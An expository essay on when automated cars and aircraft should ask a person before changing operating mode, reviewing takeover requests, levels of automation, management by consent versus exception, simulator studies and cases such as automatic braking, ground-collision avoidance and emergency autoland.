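# When an autonomous system should ask a person before changing its operating mode

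## What a change of operating mode is, and the ways to involve a person

Cars, aircraft and industrial plants under automatic control sometimes have to slow down, stop, restrict what they do or give control back to a person because conditions change or a part fails. The designer decides in advance whether the machine makes that change alone, asks a person to decide, or makes the change itself if the person doesn't answer. Engineers and psychologists have argued over this choice since at least the 1970s, at first mostly about aircraft and process plants and more recently about cars.

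A car is driving itself on a motorway while its occupant reads. A kilometre ahead, roadworks have closed a lane and a man with a flag is directing traffic, a situation the car's software cannot handle. The car could continue slowly, which would require nothing of the occupant except accepting the risk. It could stop, which would also require nothing of the occupant at first, but someone would have to get it moving again. It could return control to the occupant, who would have to put down the book, look at the road, work out what is happening and drive. Or it could ask which of these options the occupant prefers. Answering takes no driving skill, but it does require some idea of what each option would lead to, which someone who has been reading probably doesn't have.

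An operating mode is a state of a system that determines what the system controls, by which rules, and what people have to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the example of process plants in which normal running and shut-down are automatic while operators handle start-up and abnormal conditions by hand, so a change of mode also changes somebody's job. The mode decision is the choice of whether to leave the present mode and, if so, which mode to enter. A car's software may determine that it has to leave its present mode but have no good basis for choosing the next one.

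The limit ahead of the car is the edge of its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed the automated driving system. A system's fallback is what it does when it reaches a limit or gets no answer. An automated car that cannot continue usually performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind much of the vocabulary of automated driving, defines that condition as a stable, stopped state. The standard allows a car to get clear of traffic before it stops or simply to stop in its own path. Stopping in its path can be quite dangerous on a motorway, so a minimal risk condition may still carry considerable risk.

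### Taking control, choosing and confirming

A message on a dashboard can ask for very different things, and talk of "asking the human" tends to run them together.

A takeover request is a signal for a person to resume control. Vehicle regulations such as UN Regulation 157 call it a transition demand. SAE International calls it a request to intervene, which its early summary sheet, *Automated driving*, defined as notice that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. By the time the signal is given, the car is going to leave its present mode whether or not the occupant agrees, but it is still uncertain whether the occupant can take over the driving.

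When the system asks a person to choose between options, such as waiting behind roadworks or leaving at the next exit, the person makes the judgement and the machine carries it out. The person has to understand the alternatives but does not need to touch the wheel. When the system asks a person to confirm a proposal, the person only has to accept or reject one plan. That makes it the easiest of the three requests to answer, and also the easiest to answer without looking up.

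An occupant who mistakes a takeover request for a confirmation request presses a button and goes back to reading, and a few seconds later nobody may be driving. The opposite mistake leads the occupant to grab the wheel unnecessarily.

Takeover requests also run against a clock, for which researchers have a small vocabulary. The time budget is the time between the request and the point at which the system can no longer cope. The takeover time is the time between the request and the person's first deliberate control input. The takeover buffer is what is left of the budget after that:

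takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

Suppose the car can cope for ten seconds after its request and the occupant first steers after seven. The occupant then has a buffer of three seconds to do whatever the roadworks require. If the occupant first steered at 9.5 seconds, that would still count as a takeover within the time budget, but it would be of very little use, leaving only half a second to act.

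### The Sheridan and Verplank scale

The usual way of describing how people and machines share a decision comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote undersea vehicles with their manipulators and sensors, and proposed ten levels between full human control and full automation. According to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the aim was to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or it wasn't. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, gave a shorter version with nine steps, which run roughly as follows:

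1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer suggests many ways to do the task.
3. The computer ranks them.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
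9. The computer acts and ignores the person.

The dispute about mode changes is mostly about steps 5, 6 and 7, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. At step 5 the system stays in its present mode, at step 6 it changes mode when the time runs out, and at step 7 it has already changed.

Step 5 is management by consent, in which the machine proposes a change but may not make it until a person agrees. Step 6 is management by exception, in which the machine makes the change unless a person stops it. At step 7, the person may be able to reverse the change but has no chance to prevent it. Consent is the cautious choice as long as the present mode can safely continue. In the motorway case it can't, because a car that waited for approval before doing anything would keep heading for the cones.

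A takeover request fits this scale badly because the steps describe ways of dividing up a decision, whereas a takeover request hands over the task itself. Under a veto rule, the machine goes ahead with its proposal if the person doesn't respond, but if the person doesn't respond to a request to take over driving, the machine can't hand over and has to do something else.

Critics have complained that the scale gives no guidance on design, but Sheridan replies in his textbook that the 1978 report never set out to give any. The complaint that a single scale cannot capture everything is better founded. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a refinement that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made in 2000, which separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car could then detect the roadworks and work out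 the options without help, but leave the choice to its occupant. Shneiderman would go further and measure automation and human control on separate axes, since a good design may score high on both. The National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* contains the same objection, that the levels treat control as zero-sum, and cites automated parking, which drivers can choose whether to use. The objection seems right for a parking aid, but it has less force when a mode change must be decided within a few seconds, because the change then either waits for a person or it doesn't.

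Involving the person at more points doesn't reliably help either. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with a dynamic control task in which performance was significantly worse when people and computer produced the options together than when either produced them alone. When the computer selected the option, performance improved only slightly, but workload was lower and people had higher situation awareness, which means noticing what matters around them, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. This is one laboratory task, but it suggests that taking a decision away from people doesn't always leave them knowing less.

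### What the SAE levels ask of people

SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses a different scale for cars, from Level 0 to Level 5, based on what the person and the system are each supposed to do. Three levels matter most here.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the person remains the driver, supervises the whole time and steps in as needed without waiting for a request. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain. The person need not supervise but must be ready to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking. The person then drives on or stops the car. Some Level 3 cars can stop by themselves in favourable places, such as those with a clear shoulder, but Level 3 does not guarantee this. At Level 4, the system reaches a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. The table of roles in Simmons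 Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* therefore lists the occupant as a passenger, who may take over after a request but need not. A Level 4 designer may rule out a takeover if that lowers the risk of a crash.

So the person reading on the motorway is a different problem at each level. At Level 2, the driver is at fault for reading. At Level 3, the design depends on the takeover request. SAE International gives an example much like the roadworks case, in which a system for motorway traffic jams meets a crash scene and asks the person to take over, and the person drives around it. At Level 4, the car can ask, but it has to be able to manage if the person refuses or doesn't respond.

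These roles describe what a person is expected to do. The standard states that a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This is sensible in a classification, but it means that a car's automation level is not evidence of what the person in it is doing.

Not everyone whom a machine might ask is a driver, either.

| Person | Can see | Can do | Can be expected to know |
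|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, or occupant on call at Level 3 | The road, after looking up | Steer, brake, stop | How to drive; the automation only in outline |
| Passenger | The view from a seat, perhaps a screen | Answer a question or request a stop; may have no controls | Where they want to go |
| Pilot | Instruments, and sometimes little outside | Fly by hand or select an automatic mode, but not pull over | Procedures and modes, from training |
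| Remote assistant | What the cameras and data link deliver | Answer the vehicle's questions | The vehicle's limits and the operator's rules |

In remote assistance, a person outside the vehicle responds to its requests for help without steering it. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes this from remote driving, in which the remote person takes over the whole driving task. A remote assistant could sensibly tell the car which side of the cones to pass, but it would be absurd to send a takeover request to a passenger who is twelve years old, is asleep, or has never held a licence.

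### Out of the loop

Even a qualified person who has only been monitoring is poorly placed to step in. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and Bainbridge's 1983 paper is the classic account of it. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operators to watch the machine and do the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the result as more and more jobs with a great deal of responsibility and hardly anything to do.

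Bainbridge gives several reasons why such people do badly when they have to act. Manual skill fades without use, so a once experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner and make it oscillate around its target. People are also slow to recall knowledge they rarely use. And the operator needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information. Monitoring does not keep the picture current, because vigilance experiments cited by Bainbridge found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens.

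The paper is a review and an argument, with no new experiment. It is mainly about process plants, and some of it applies only partly to cars. Skill is probably less of a problem in cars, because a motorist who still drives by hand most days has not lost it, and a stretch of road is simpler to understand than a refinery. But awareness is probably harder, since a driver who has been reading on the motorway starts with no picture of the traffic and has seconds where a plant operator may have minutes.

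Bainbridge still allowed for people to take over in some cases. Where shutting down is simple and has only minor consequences, the plant should do it automatically. Where the process has to continue, as with an aircraft in the air, a person can take over if the process will stay stable for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. A car near roadworks falls between these cases, since stopping is simple but the consequences are not always minor.

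A person can also be skilled, awake and looking at the instruments, and still be wrong about which mode the system is in, a problem known as mode confusion. Sheridan illustrates it with Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that began a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which switched the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. Neither the pilots nor the observer with them noticed the change. Airspeed fell, the crew tried and failed to climb away from 100 feet, and the aircraft struck the seawall. The accident report blamed expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation; Sheridan adds that there may be more modes than busy people can keep track of. The crash shows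 a limit of step 7, since informing people only works if they take the information in. A request for consent might have exposed the misunderstanding, or it might have been one more thing to deal with on a bad approach.

Sheridan also asks how long automation should wait before it takes control, and designers have given three kinds of answer. Some want the system to ask first and change nothing until a person agrees, because people bear the consequences and may know what the sensors miss. Others want it to change mode on its own and then report the change, because people are often least ready to judge a change when one is needed. The rest want it to ask, wait for a fixed time, and then carry out a fallback that does not need an answer.

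## The case for asking the person first

Management by consent takes time because the machine has to wait for an answer, so it needs to offer some benefit in return. The person bears the consequences, may know things the sensors miss, and may want something that no sensor could detect. Having to approve each change may also help them keep track of what the system is doing.

### What the machine can't find out alone

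The simplest cases concern what the person wants. An airliner's flight management computer stores the route and the heights at which the aircraft should pass certain points on the way down. When the pilot of a Boeing 757 changes the landing runway, the computer deletes those heights. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, traces this to a guess by the designers. A new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which makes the old descent useless. But sometimes air traffic control has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway and still expects it to keep to the old heights. Pilots quite often don't notice the deletion and so miss a height that the controller assigned. If the computer asked whether to keep the old descent, the pilot would usually know the answer at once.

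A question might also have helped in another of Olson's cases, the 1995 crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia. Controllers had cleared the crew to fly direct to a point named ROZO. The crew entered only "R", which the computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá, nearly 100 miles in the wrong direction. The aircraft almost reversed course while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to notice. A human colleague would probably have queried an instruction to fly away from the destination. But the crew was in a hurry after accepting an unexpected straight-in approach, and people in a hurry may confirm things without reading them.

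People may also understand the surroundings better than the machine does. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, says that no designer can foresee everything that will happen in a complex environment, so operators have to use their experience and judgement to handle the rest. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, says people can pick signals out of noise and reason under uncertainty, and cites failures nobody had predicted, such as the engine failure on a DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989.

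Billings also thought that computers could learn from experience only in narrow, well-understood domains, which is no longer a safe assumption. The limits of sensors and software become a weaker reason to ask a person as the technology improves. People's preferences are a more lasting reason, since a sharper camera doesn't show whether a passenger would rather arrive late or take a bumpy road.

### Billings and the principle of command

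Billings, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote his guidelines after a series of accidents in which the crew and the automation had worked badly together. He starts from the principle that the human operator must be in command. US regulations make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grant nearly unlimited authority to match, and Billings treats this as an axiom. His practical reason is that automation fails unpredictably, and somebody has to notice the failure, correct it and carry on.

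Billings's other principles follow from this one. To command a flight, a pilot has to take an active part in it, which requires information about it. The automation therefore has to be predictable, and the pilot has to be able to monitor it. The automation should also monitor the pilot, because people fail too. The pilot has to know what the automation is set to do, and the automation has to have information about what the pilot intends. Billings calls this human-centred automation, meaning automation that works cooperatively with people towards stated objectives.

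In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings's objection that you cannot hold air traffic controllers responsible for something over which they lack full authority. Whether or not it holds in law, the objection is a fair one to a system that changes mode by itself and leaves a person to answer for the result.

Billings calls automation that oversteps its authority insubordinate. Some engine controllers of his day cut an engine to idle when they detected that it was turning too fast, whether or not the other engines were running. A pilot with one working engine left might well prefer to risk damaging it. Requiring the pilot's consent would leave that choice to the pilot, provided the engine lasted long enough for the pilot to decide.

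For similar reasons, Billings objects to hard limits on how steeply a pilot may bank or climb. He cites a crew who needed an abrupt 50-degree bank to avoid a collision, and argues that a designer who rules out such a manoeuvre has taken over ultimate command of the aircraft. He concedes that such emergencies are so rare that evidence for either philosophy is difficult to get.

The Airbus A320 requires a modest form of consent from the pilot, who must enable a programmed descent from cruising altitude before it begins. Billings knew of no earlier example in an aircraft. He expected pilots to benefit because they would know what the system was about to do and could stop it if they thought the timing was wrong.

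An accident involving a China Airlines 747 suggests why asking first might matter. The aircraft lost an engine off San Francisco while flying higher than its remaining three engines could sustain. According to Olson, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level as the aircraft slowed, and the crew had little indication of how much. When they disconnected it, the force needed to hold the aircraft level surprised them. The aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered, and it suffered structural damage. Billings attributes the accident at least partly to the crew being too remote from what the machine was doing. If the autopilot had needed their approval to keep compensating, they might have become involved again while the aircraft was still level.

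The argument has a gap, though, because being in command doesn't require consenting to every change. Commanders can delegate, and a system that changes mode by itself but lets the pilot reverse the change arguably leaves the pilot in command. Billings himself wanted pilots to have a range of options, and he called management by consent attractive and worth exploring, which is much weaker than making it a rule.

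The claim that asking people keeps them informed is also plausible but not well established. In Endsley and Kaber's laboratory task, people had higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option. Billings warned that pilots resent tasks that exist only to check that they are still there, and find ways around them. People would probably respond the same way to a consent rule that produces a stream of trivial questions.

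### What pilots prefer

*Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots on management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent and most often cited control as the reason. Their experience may have contributed to this preference, since 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some time. Many also found automation too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both.

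The pilots' preference for management by consent shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not very critical. Pilots understandably would rather not approve trivial changes, but the effects of time pressure and workload are harder to reconcile with the case for consent, because a mode change is often needed just when the crew is busy and has little time. For example, an engine problem on a difficult approach is critical enough to justify asking the crew, but there may be too little time to ask.

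A survey also measures what pilots want, which may differ from what helps them perform well. Airline pilots have trained on the modes they would be approving, unlike a passenger reading in the back of a car.

### A car that asks for a decision and keeps driving

Walch, Sieber and colleagues proposed in *Towards Cooperative Driving* (2016) that an automated car in difficulty should first ask its occupant to make a decision, which the car would then carry out, rather than ask the occupant to take over driving.

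In one example, a car on a country road comes up behind another car stopped in its lane. The sensors register only a stationary object, but the occupant can look up and see whether there has been an accident or a breakdown, or whether somebody has parked badly. The occupant may want to stop and help after an accident, but has no reason to wait behind a badly parked car. The car therefore offers the occupant a choice between stopping behind the obstacle and passing it, and the automation keeps steering either way.

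An occupant who chooses to wait mainly has to accept a delay, and can change the decision a minute later. Choosing to pass sends the car into the oncoming lane. If a bend or a hill blocks the sensors' view, an occupant who taps "pass" also has to judge whether anything is coming, which the car was unable to do.

If the occupant rejects or ignores the proposals, the car issues a takeover request, and if nobody responds, it stops. So Walch and colleagues did not rely on consent alone, even though they proposed a system built around asking.

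Thirty-two people, mostly students, tried the idea in a driving simulator. They watched film trailers on a screen beside the steering wheel while the car drove at 80 km/h towards a broken-down vehicle. At 200 metres from the vehicle, the car displayed a warning for four seconds and began slowing to 40 km/h. It then offered to turn off the road before the obstacle or to hand over control, and in some trials it also offered to pass. Waiting was not one of the options, although the car stopped behind the obstacle if the participant did not answer.

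Participants took between ten and eleven seconds on average to choose. Choosing by touch was about a second faster than by speech, and a third option added roughly half a second. If the 18-second time budget included the warning, as the distances suggest, only about three seconds were left after a typical answer. That may be long enough for the car to act on its instructions, but it is very little time for a person who has just decided to drive.

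Participants' answers were mostly good. When the car's proposals were lawful, participants accepted one of them in 238 of 256 trials (93%). Afterwards, 26 of the 32 participants said they preferred choosing from the car's proposals to handling the situation by hand, and 14 said they had assessed the situation and the proposals before choosing.

In the other 128 trials, a sign closed the side road and none of the car's proposals was legal, so the participants should have taken over. Ten of them accepted a proposal anyway, in a total of 19 trials (15%). Three later reported that they had misread the sign. This error rate is not reassuring, because the experimenters had told everyone in advance that some proposals might break the traffic rules and rewarded participants for avoiding violations. Nobody was in danger, however, and the same obstacle appeared twelve times. A driver who sees such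 a prompt once a year would have less practice, but might also be less likely to answer out of habit.

In *Cooperative Overtaking*, Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019) asked drivers for a harder judgement. Their experiment also had 32 participants. A slower vehicle ahead blocked the automated car's view of oncoming traffic, so the car asked the driver whether to overtake. The driver looked and approved, and the car steered. During the two or three seconds it took to change lanes, either the driver or the car could cancel the manoeuvre.

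The experimenters compared two ways for a driver to approve a manoeuvre. The driver either tapped a button to start and tapped again to cancel, or held the button down and let go to cancel. Participants found both usable and preferred both to overtaking by hand, but they cancelled faster when holding the button. Holding seems the better design for a risky manoeuvre, because the driver can withdraw consent just by letting go.

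Eye tracking showed that most participants checked the traffic before they approved, but in more complex situations they neglected the traffic behind them. Walch and colleagues concluded that the car should monitor whether the driver has looked everywhere that matters before it acts on an approval. This goes well beyond asking whoever knows best, because the car would also be supervising the person's judgement.

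### What to ask a passenger

Participants in the 2016 experiment had to hold a driving licence. A passenger in a driverless taxi may never have driven, so a designer has to consider what a person would need in order to answer the system's question well.

| Question | What a good answer needs | Can a passenger answer? |
|---|---|---|
| End the trip early? | Knowing one's own situation | Yes |
| Take a bumpy shortcut or a much longer road? | A preference, and fair estimates of both times | Yes |
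| Has the car ahead broken down, or is it parked? | A clear view and ordinary experience | Often, if awake and looking |
| Is there room to overtake? | Judging speed and distance, ahead and behind | Only with driving experience, and not reliably |

The first two are questions of preference, so the passenger's answer settles them, since passengers know best what they want. The last has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, and getting it wrong also endangers people in other vehicles, who haven't agreed to the risk. The car shouldn't ask a passenger that question merely because it is uncertain. The question about the stationary car lies in between. A passenger can report what is visible, but the car should treat the report as information, not as permission to pull out.

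Industry guidance from 2020 makes much the same division. Edward Straub, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, describes it in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The guidance covers fleets of Level 4 and Level 5 cars that run without human drivers, and recommends that each car have at least one of two emergency features. The first lets a passenger command a controlled stop, after which the fleet operator may restart the car. The second lets the passenger call the operator, who can then reroute the car or have it pull over.

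Straub compares these features to the emergency buttons in a lift, whose riders neither control nor supervise it. The emergency may be unrelated to the driving, such as someone falling ill, and the car might have no other way to detect it. The passenger decides that the car should stop, but needs no driving skill to stop it.

This is narrower than management by consent. The passenger can start a change of mode but cannot veto a stop that the car makes by itself. That seems right for a safety stop, because a passenger who is late for a train has a strong reason to refuse one and may not know why the car proposed it.

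There is little direct evidence about which decisions passengers of driverless cars want to make. The closest is a simulator study by Brand, Baumann and Schmitz (2024), *Bridging system limits with human–machine‑cooperation*. Participants rode in a Level 4 car that reached its limits in five city traffic situations, none of them urgent. They tried four ways of getting the car going again, from pressing a button to driving it themselves with steering wheel and pedals.

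Participants felt more comfortable and saw more personal benefit when they had less to do. They rated every arrangement as safe, but preferred to be more involved in situations that seemed less safe. The surveyed pilots, by contrast, accepted less involvement under pressure. Urgency may explain the difference, since a person in a stationary car can take time to look around before answering.

Brand and colleagues' results apply only partly to driverless taxis. A taxi without pedals can't offer its passenger the option with the most involvement, so passengers who want more control in bad traffic would need another way to get it, perhaps by calling the operator. An answer that takes little effort to give can also be hard to get right. A passenger can confirm that a junction is clear by pressing a button, but deciding whether it is clear still requires a driver's judgement.

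### Consent without understanding

A person's agreement means little if they understand little of what they are agreeing to. Billings insisted that consent be informed, but admitted that designers did not yet know how to keep people from giving it without much thought.

An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 after its crew tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, and Olson explains that the same input in that mode was a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft came down several miles short of the runway. The crew had entered the instruction themselves, so requiring their agreement would not by itself have protected them. A prompt could have helped only by showing them what the entry meant in that mode, for example by displaying where the descent would end.

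Olson also points to research in which pilots often misunderstood how their automation behaves. They may approve one change while expecting another. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, later tested in a simulator how well airline pilots decide about changes that a machine proposes.

Some designs are meant to help the driver understand the situation before asking for a decision. Walch and colleagues suggested highlighting road signs after some of their participants misread one. In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen and colleagues gave 27 simulator participants a "Sneak Peek" function, which let them shift the automated car sideways to see past the vehicle in front before accepting a proposal to overtake. An ordinary prompt relies on what the driver already knows. Checking the road first takes time, which is available behind a slow lorry but may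 not be when the car is closing on an obstacle.

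## The case for the machine acting alone

A car closing on an obstacle may have no time to ask its driver before acting. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use a case like this to challenge the principle that people must always have final authority over automation. In their example, the car in front brakes hard, but the driver behind is distracted and hasn't braked. The second car could warn the driver and leave the braking to them, or it could brake by itself.

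### Warning against braking

In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the car's computer first judges whether the traffic is safe. If it judges the traffic unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it intervenes only if the driver isn't. Either judgement can be wrong, so the notation separates the facts from the computer's conclusions, which appear in quotation marks:

- U and S mean that the traffic really is unsafe or safe. "U" and "S" mean that the computer judges it unsafe or safe.
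- A and NA mean that the driver really is or isn't taking the necessary action, here braking. "A" and "NA" are the computer's judgements about that.
- IA means that the driver initiates the action after a warning.

P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer recognises a hazard when there is one, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it recognises a driver who isn't braking.

Suppose the hazard is real and the driver hasn't braked. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the hazard, recognises that the driver is doing nothing, and the driver then reacts. If the computer's two judgements fail independently of each other, the probabilities multiply:

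P(warning prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to react, so the last factor drops out:

P(braking prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

In an invented example, the probability of recognising the hazard is 0.95, of recognising that the driver is inactive 0.99, and of the driver reacting successfully to a warning 0.80. A warning would then prevent the accident with probability 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.75. Automatic braking would prevent it with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. In a thousand such emergencies, braking would prevent about 188 more accidents than a warning would.

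In this model, automatic braking can never do worse than a warning, because it removes a factor that can't be greater than one. The size of the gain depends on how often people fail to react. The model also overstates how well warnings work, because it counts every driver who starts to brake as having avoided the accident, including those who brake too late.

### When wrongful braking cancels the gain

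The computer may also detect a hazard where there is none. In safe traffic with a driver who has no reason to brake, it intervenes wrongly with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). The probability is the same for a warning as for braking, but a needless warning is annoying, whereas needless emergency braking may get the car hit from behind.

Inagaki and Sheridan don't put numbers on these harms, so finding the break-even point takes some further assumptions. Let n be the number of wrongful brakings for each real emergency, and h the chance that one of them causes an accident as bad as those the system is meant to prevent. If false warnings cause no accidents, braking does better than warning as long as

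n × h < P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × (1 − P(IA|warning))

With the values above, the right-hand side is about 0.19. If one wrongful braking in a hundred causes a comparable accident, the gain disappears at about 19 wrongful brakings per emergency.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce nineteen wrongful brakings per emergency, because harmless situations are far more common than emergencies. Suppose the computer assesses 10,000 harmless situations for each emergency. It would reach 19 wrongful brakings with a false-alarm rate, P("U"|S), of only 0.19%. At a rate of 0.5%, it would brake wrongly about 50 times and cause roughly half an accident for each emergency, which is better than having no system but worse than a warning. The margin also shrinks as drivers get better at responding to warnings. If 95% of them reacted, about five wrongful brakings would cancel the gain.

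These formulas leave out a timing advantage of automatic braking. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer could reduce false alarms by collecting more information and deciding as late as possible. A warning has to leave the driver time to react, so a car that brakes by itself can wait longer and should be able to achieve a lower false-alarm rate than one that only warns.

Changing operating mode is harder than deciding whether to brake because the machine also has to pick the right mode, which adds another factor to the formula for acting alone. If the car in the example recognised every situation as well as before but chose the right response only 70% of the time, its probability of success would be 0.66, compared with 0.75 when relying on a driver who responds correctly 80% of the time. So the model supports acting alone when there is one obvious response, but much less clearly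 when the car has to choose between stopping in its lane and creeping past roadworks.

### Doing what people failed to do, and stopping what they want to do

Inagaki and Sheridan also model a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up from behind. The computer can warn the driver or resist the manoeuvre. Under what they call hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes.

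Hard protection prevents the most accidents because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. But it is the worst option when the computer is wrong, since it stops the driver from making a safe lane change. False alarms are also probably more common with lane changes than with braking, because the computer has to infer what the driver intends, for instance from glances at the side mirror, while it can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal.

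Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier tested both situations in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no mistakes. Warnings did worse than automatic action when drivers ignored them. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they failed to do but are more reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

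If that is right, passengers would probably tolerate a car that slows down by itself for roadworks better than one that won't take the exit they asked for. But these drivers were judging a machine that made no mistakes, and they might have stopped accepting automatic braking after a few emergency stops on an empty road.

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances, which, read strictly, would rule out a machine that chooses and carries out an action alone. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that safety sometimes requires the machine to act alone anyway, and suggest letting people take authority back from it, as soft protection does.

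### Two systems that act without asking

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not started to recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard, and then returns control. The pilot may be disoriented, unconscious after a tight turn, or concentrating on a target, and so unlikely to give a useful answer if asked. In cockpit footage from a training flight in 2016, a student passes out, his instructor radios him to recover, and the system pulls the aircraft out of its dive.

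Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a cautious system would keep interrupting them. The designers therefore ranked avoiding a collision below doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system waits until almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft. A pilot who was aware of the ground would nearly always have pulled up by then. This is the late decision that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, and it works only because no person has to react afterwards.

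Emergency autoland takes over for the rest of the flight, rather than for a few seconds like the ground-collision system, so it is a much closer parallel to a car that changes its operating mode. Garmin's version, for small aircraft, chooses an airport, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself.

In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen and landed near Denver under Garmin's system. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the system engaged automatically when the cabin altitude exceeded a safe limit, and that the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly. Some early reports had assumed that they were incapacitated. The pilots decided to leave the system engaged because they were dealing with mountains, icing and cloud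 as well as the loss of pressure.

In a training note, the Royal Australian Air Force uses a King Air's autoland after a pressurisation failure to teach when to trust automation, and says that automation can "preserve human decision space when seconds matter". That fits this case quite well, since the crew had time to decide whether to take back control while the aircraft was already flying to an airport. Asking them first would have been risky, because lack of oxygen impairs people's judgement and they often don't notice. But one good landing doesn't show how often such a system would engage when it shouldn't, or whether a crew would then disconnect it in time.

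### The supervisor's dilemma

A machine that acts first and lets people overrule it seems to combine speed with human authority. People skip the routine decisions and step in only when something is wrong. The idea dates back to at least 1911, when Frederick Taylor, the pioneer of scientific management, recommended that managers receive only condensed reports with the exceptions pointed out.

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, object that this leaves the supervisor with the hardest part of the job, deciding when to step in. They distinguish an anomaly, in which the process departs from what people expected, from an exception, in which whoever is in charge isn't coping with it. A computer can detect many anomalies by checking whether a measurement has crossed a threshold. Recognising an exception requires judging how well another person or machine is handling the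 problem and will handle it in the next few minutes.

Researchers studied a proposed air traffic control system called free flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of each other, and controllers would step in only when needed. Since no such system existed, they brought four active controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher into a laboratory, gave them mock pages from future handbooks to prepare them, and asked them to solve invented incidents together. The group worked from maps and still images of radar displays, with no strict time limit.

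Dekker and Woods describe an incident in which two streams of air traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio. The aircraft had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting had also failed, so nobody knew how high it was. It was bound for its home base, where its airline could repair it, but it might land at the nearest suitable airport instead.

One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might use twice the space the aircraft needed. Leaving the pilots in charge but requiring them to announce every manoeuvre would have swamped the controllers with messages. They considered controlling only the aircraft at the front, but those behind would still choose their own routes and might come into conflict with them. A general advisory would have helped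 little because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all, and another said the incoming pilots would have a better view of the aircraft on their own displays.

The group did not agree on any of three connected decisions: when to step in, how many aircraft to include, and how much authority to take from their pilots. Acting early meant restricting many aircraft before it was clear which ones the problem would affect, while waiting meant taking firm control of a few aircraft in a worsening situation. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that training can't remove it. Supervisors may not learn much from experience either, because a successful early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed.

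An alarm doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because somebody has to choose its threshold, and it typically comes too early to mean much or too late to be useful. They would rather have the machine continuously report how hard it is working to stay on target, so that the supervisor can look into a difficulty before the machine reaches its limit. Such reports might have helped the China Airlines crew whose autopilot was using more and more force to hold the wings level.

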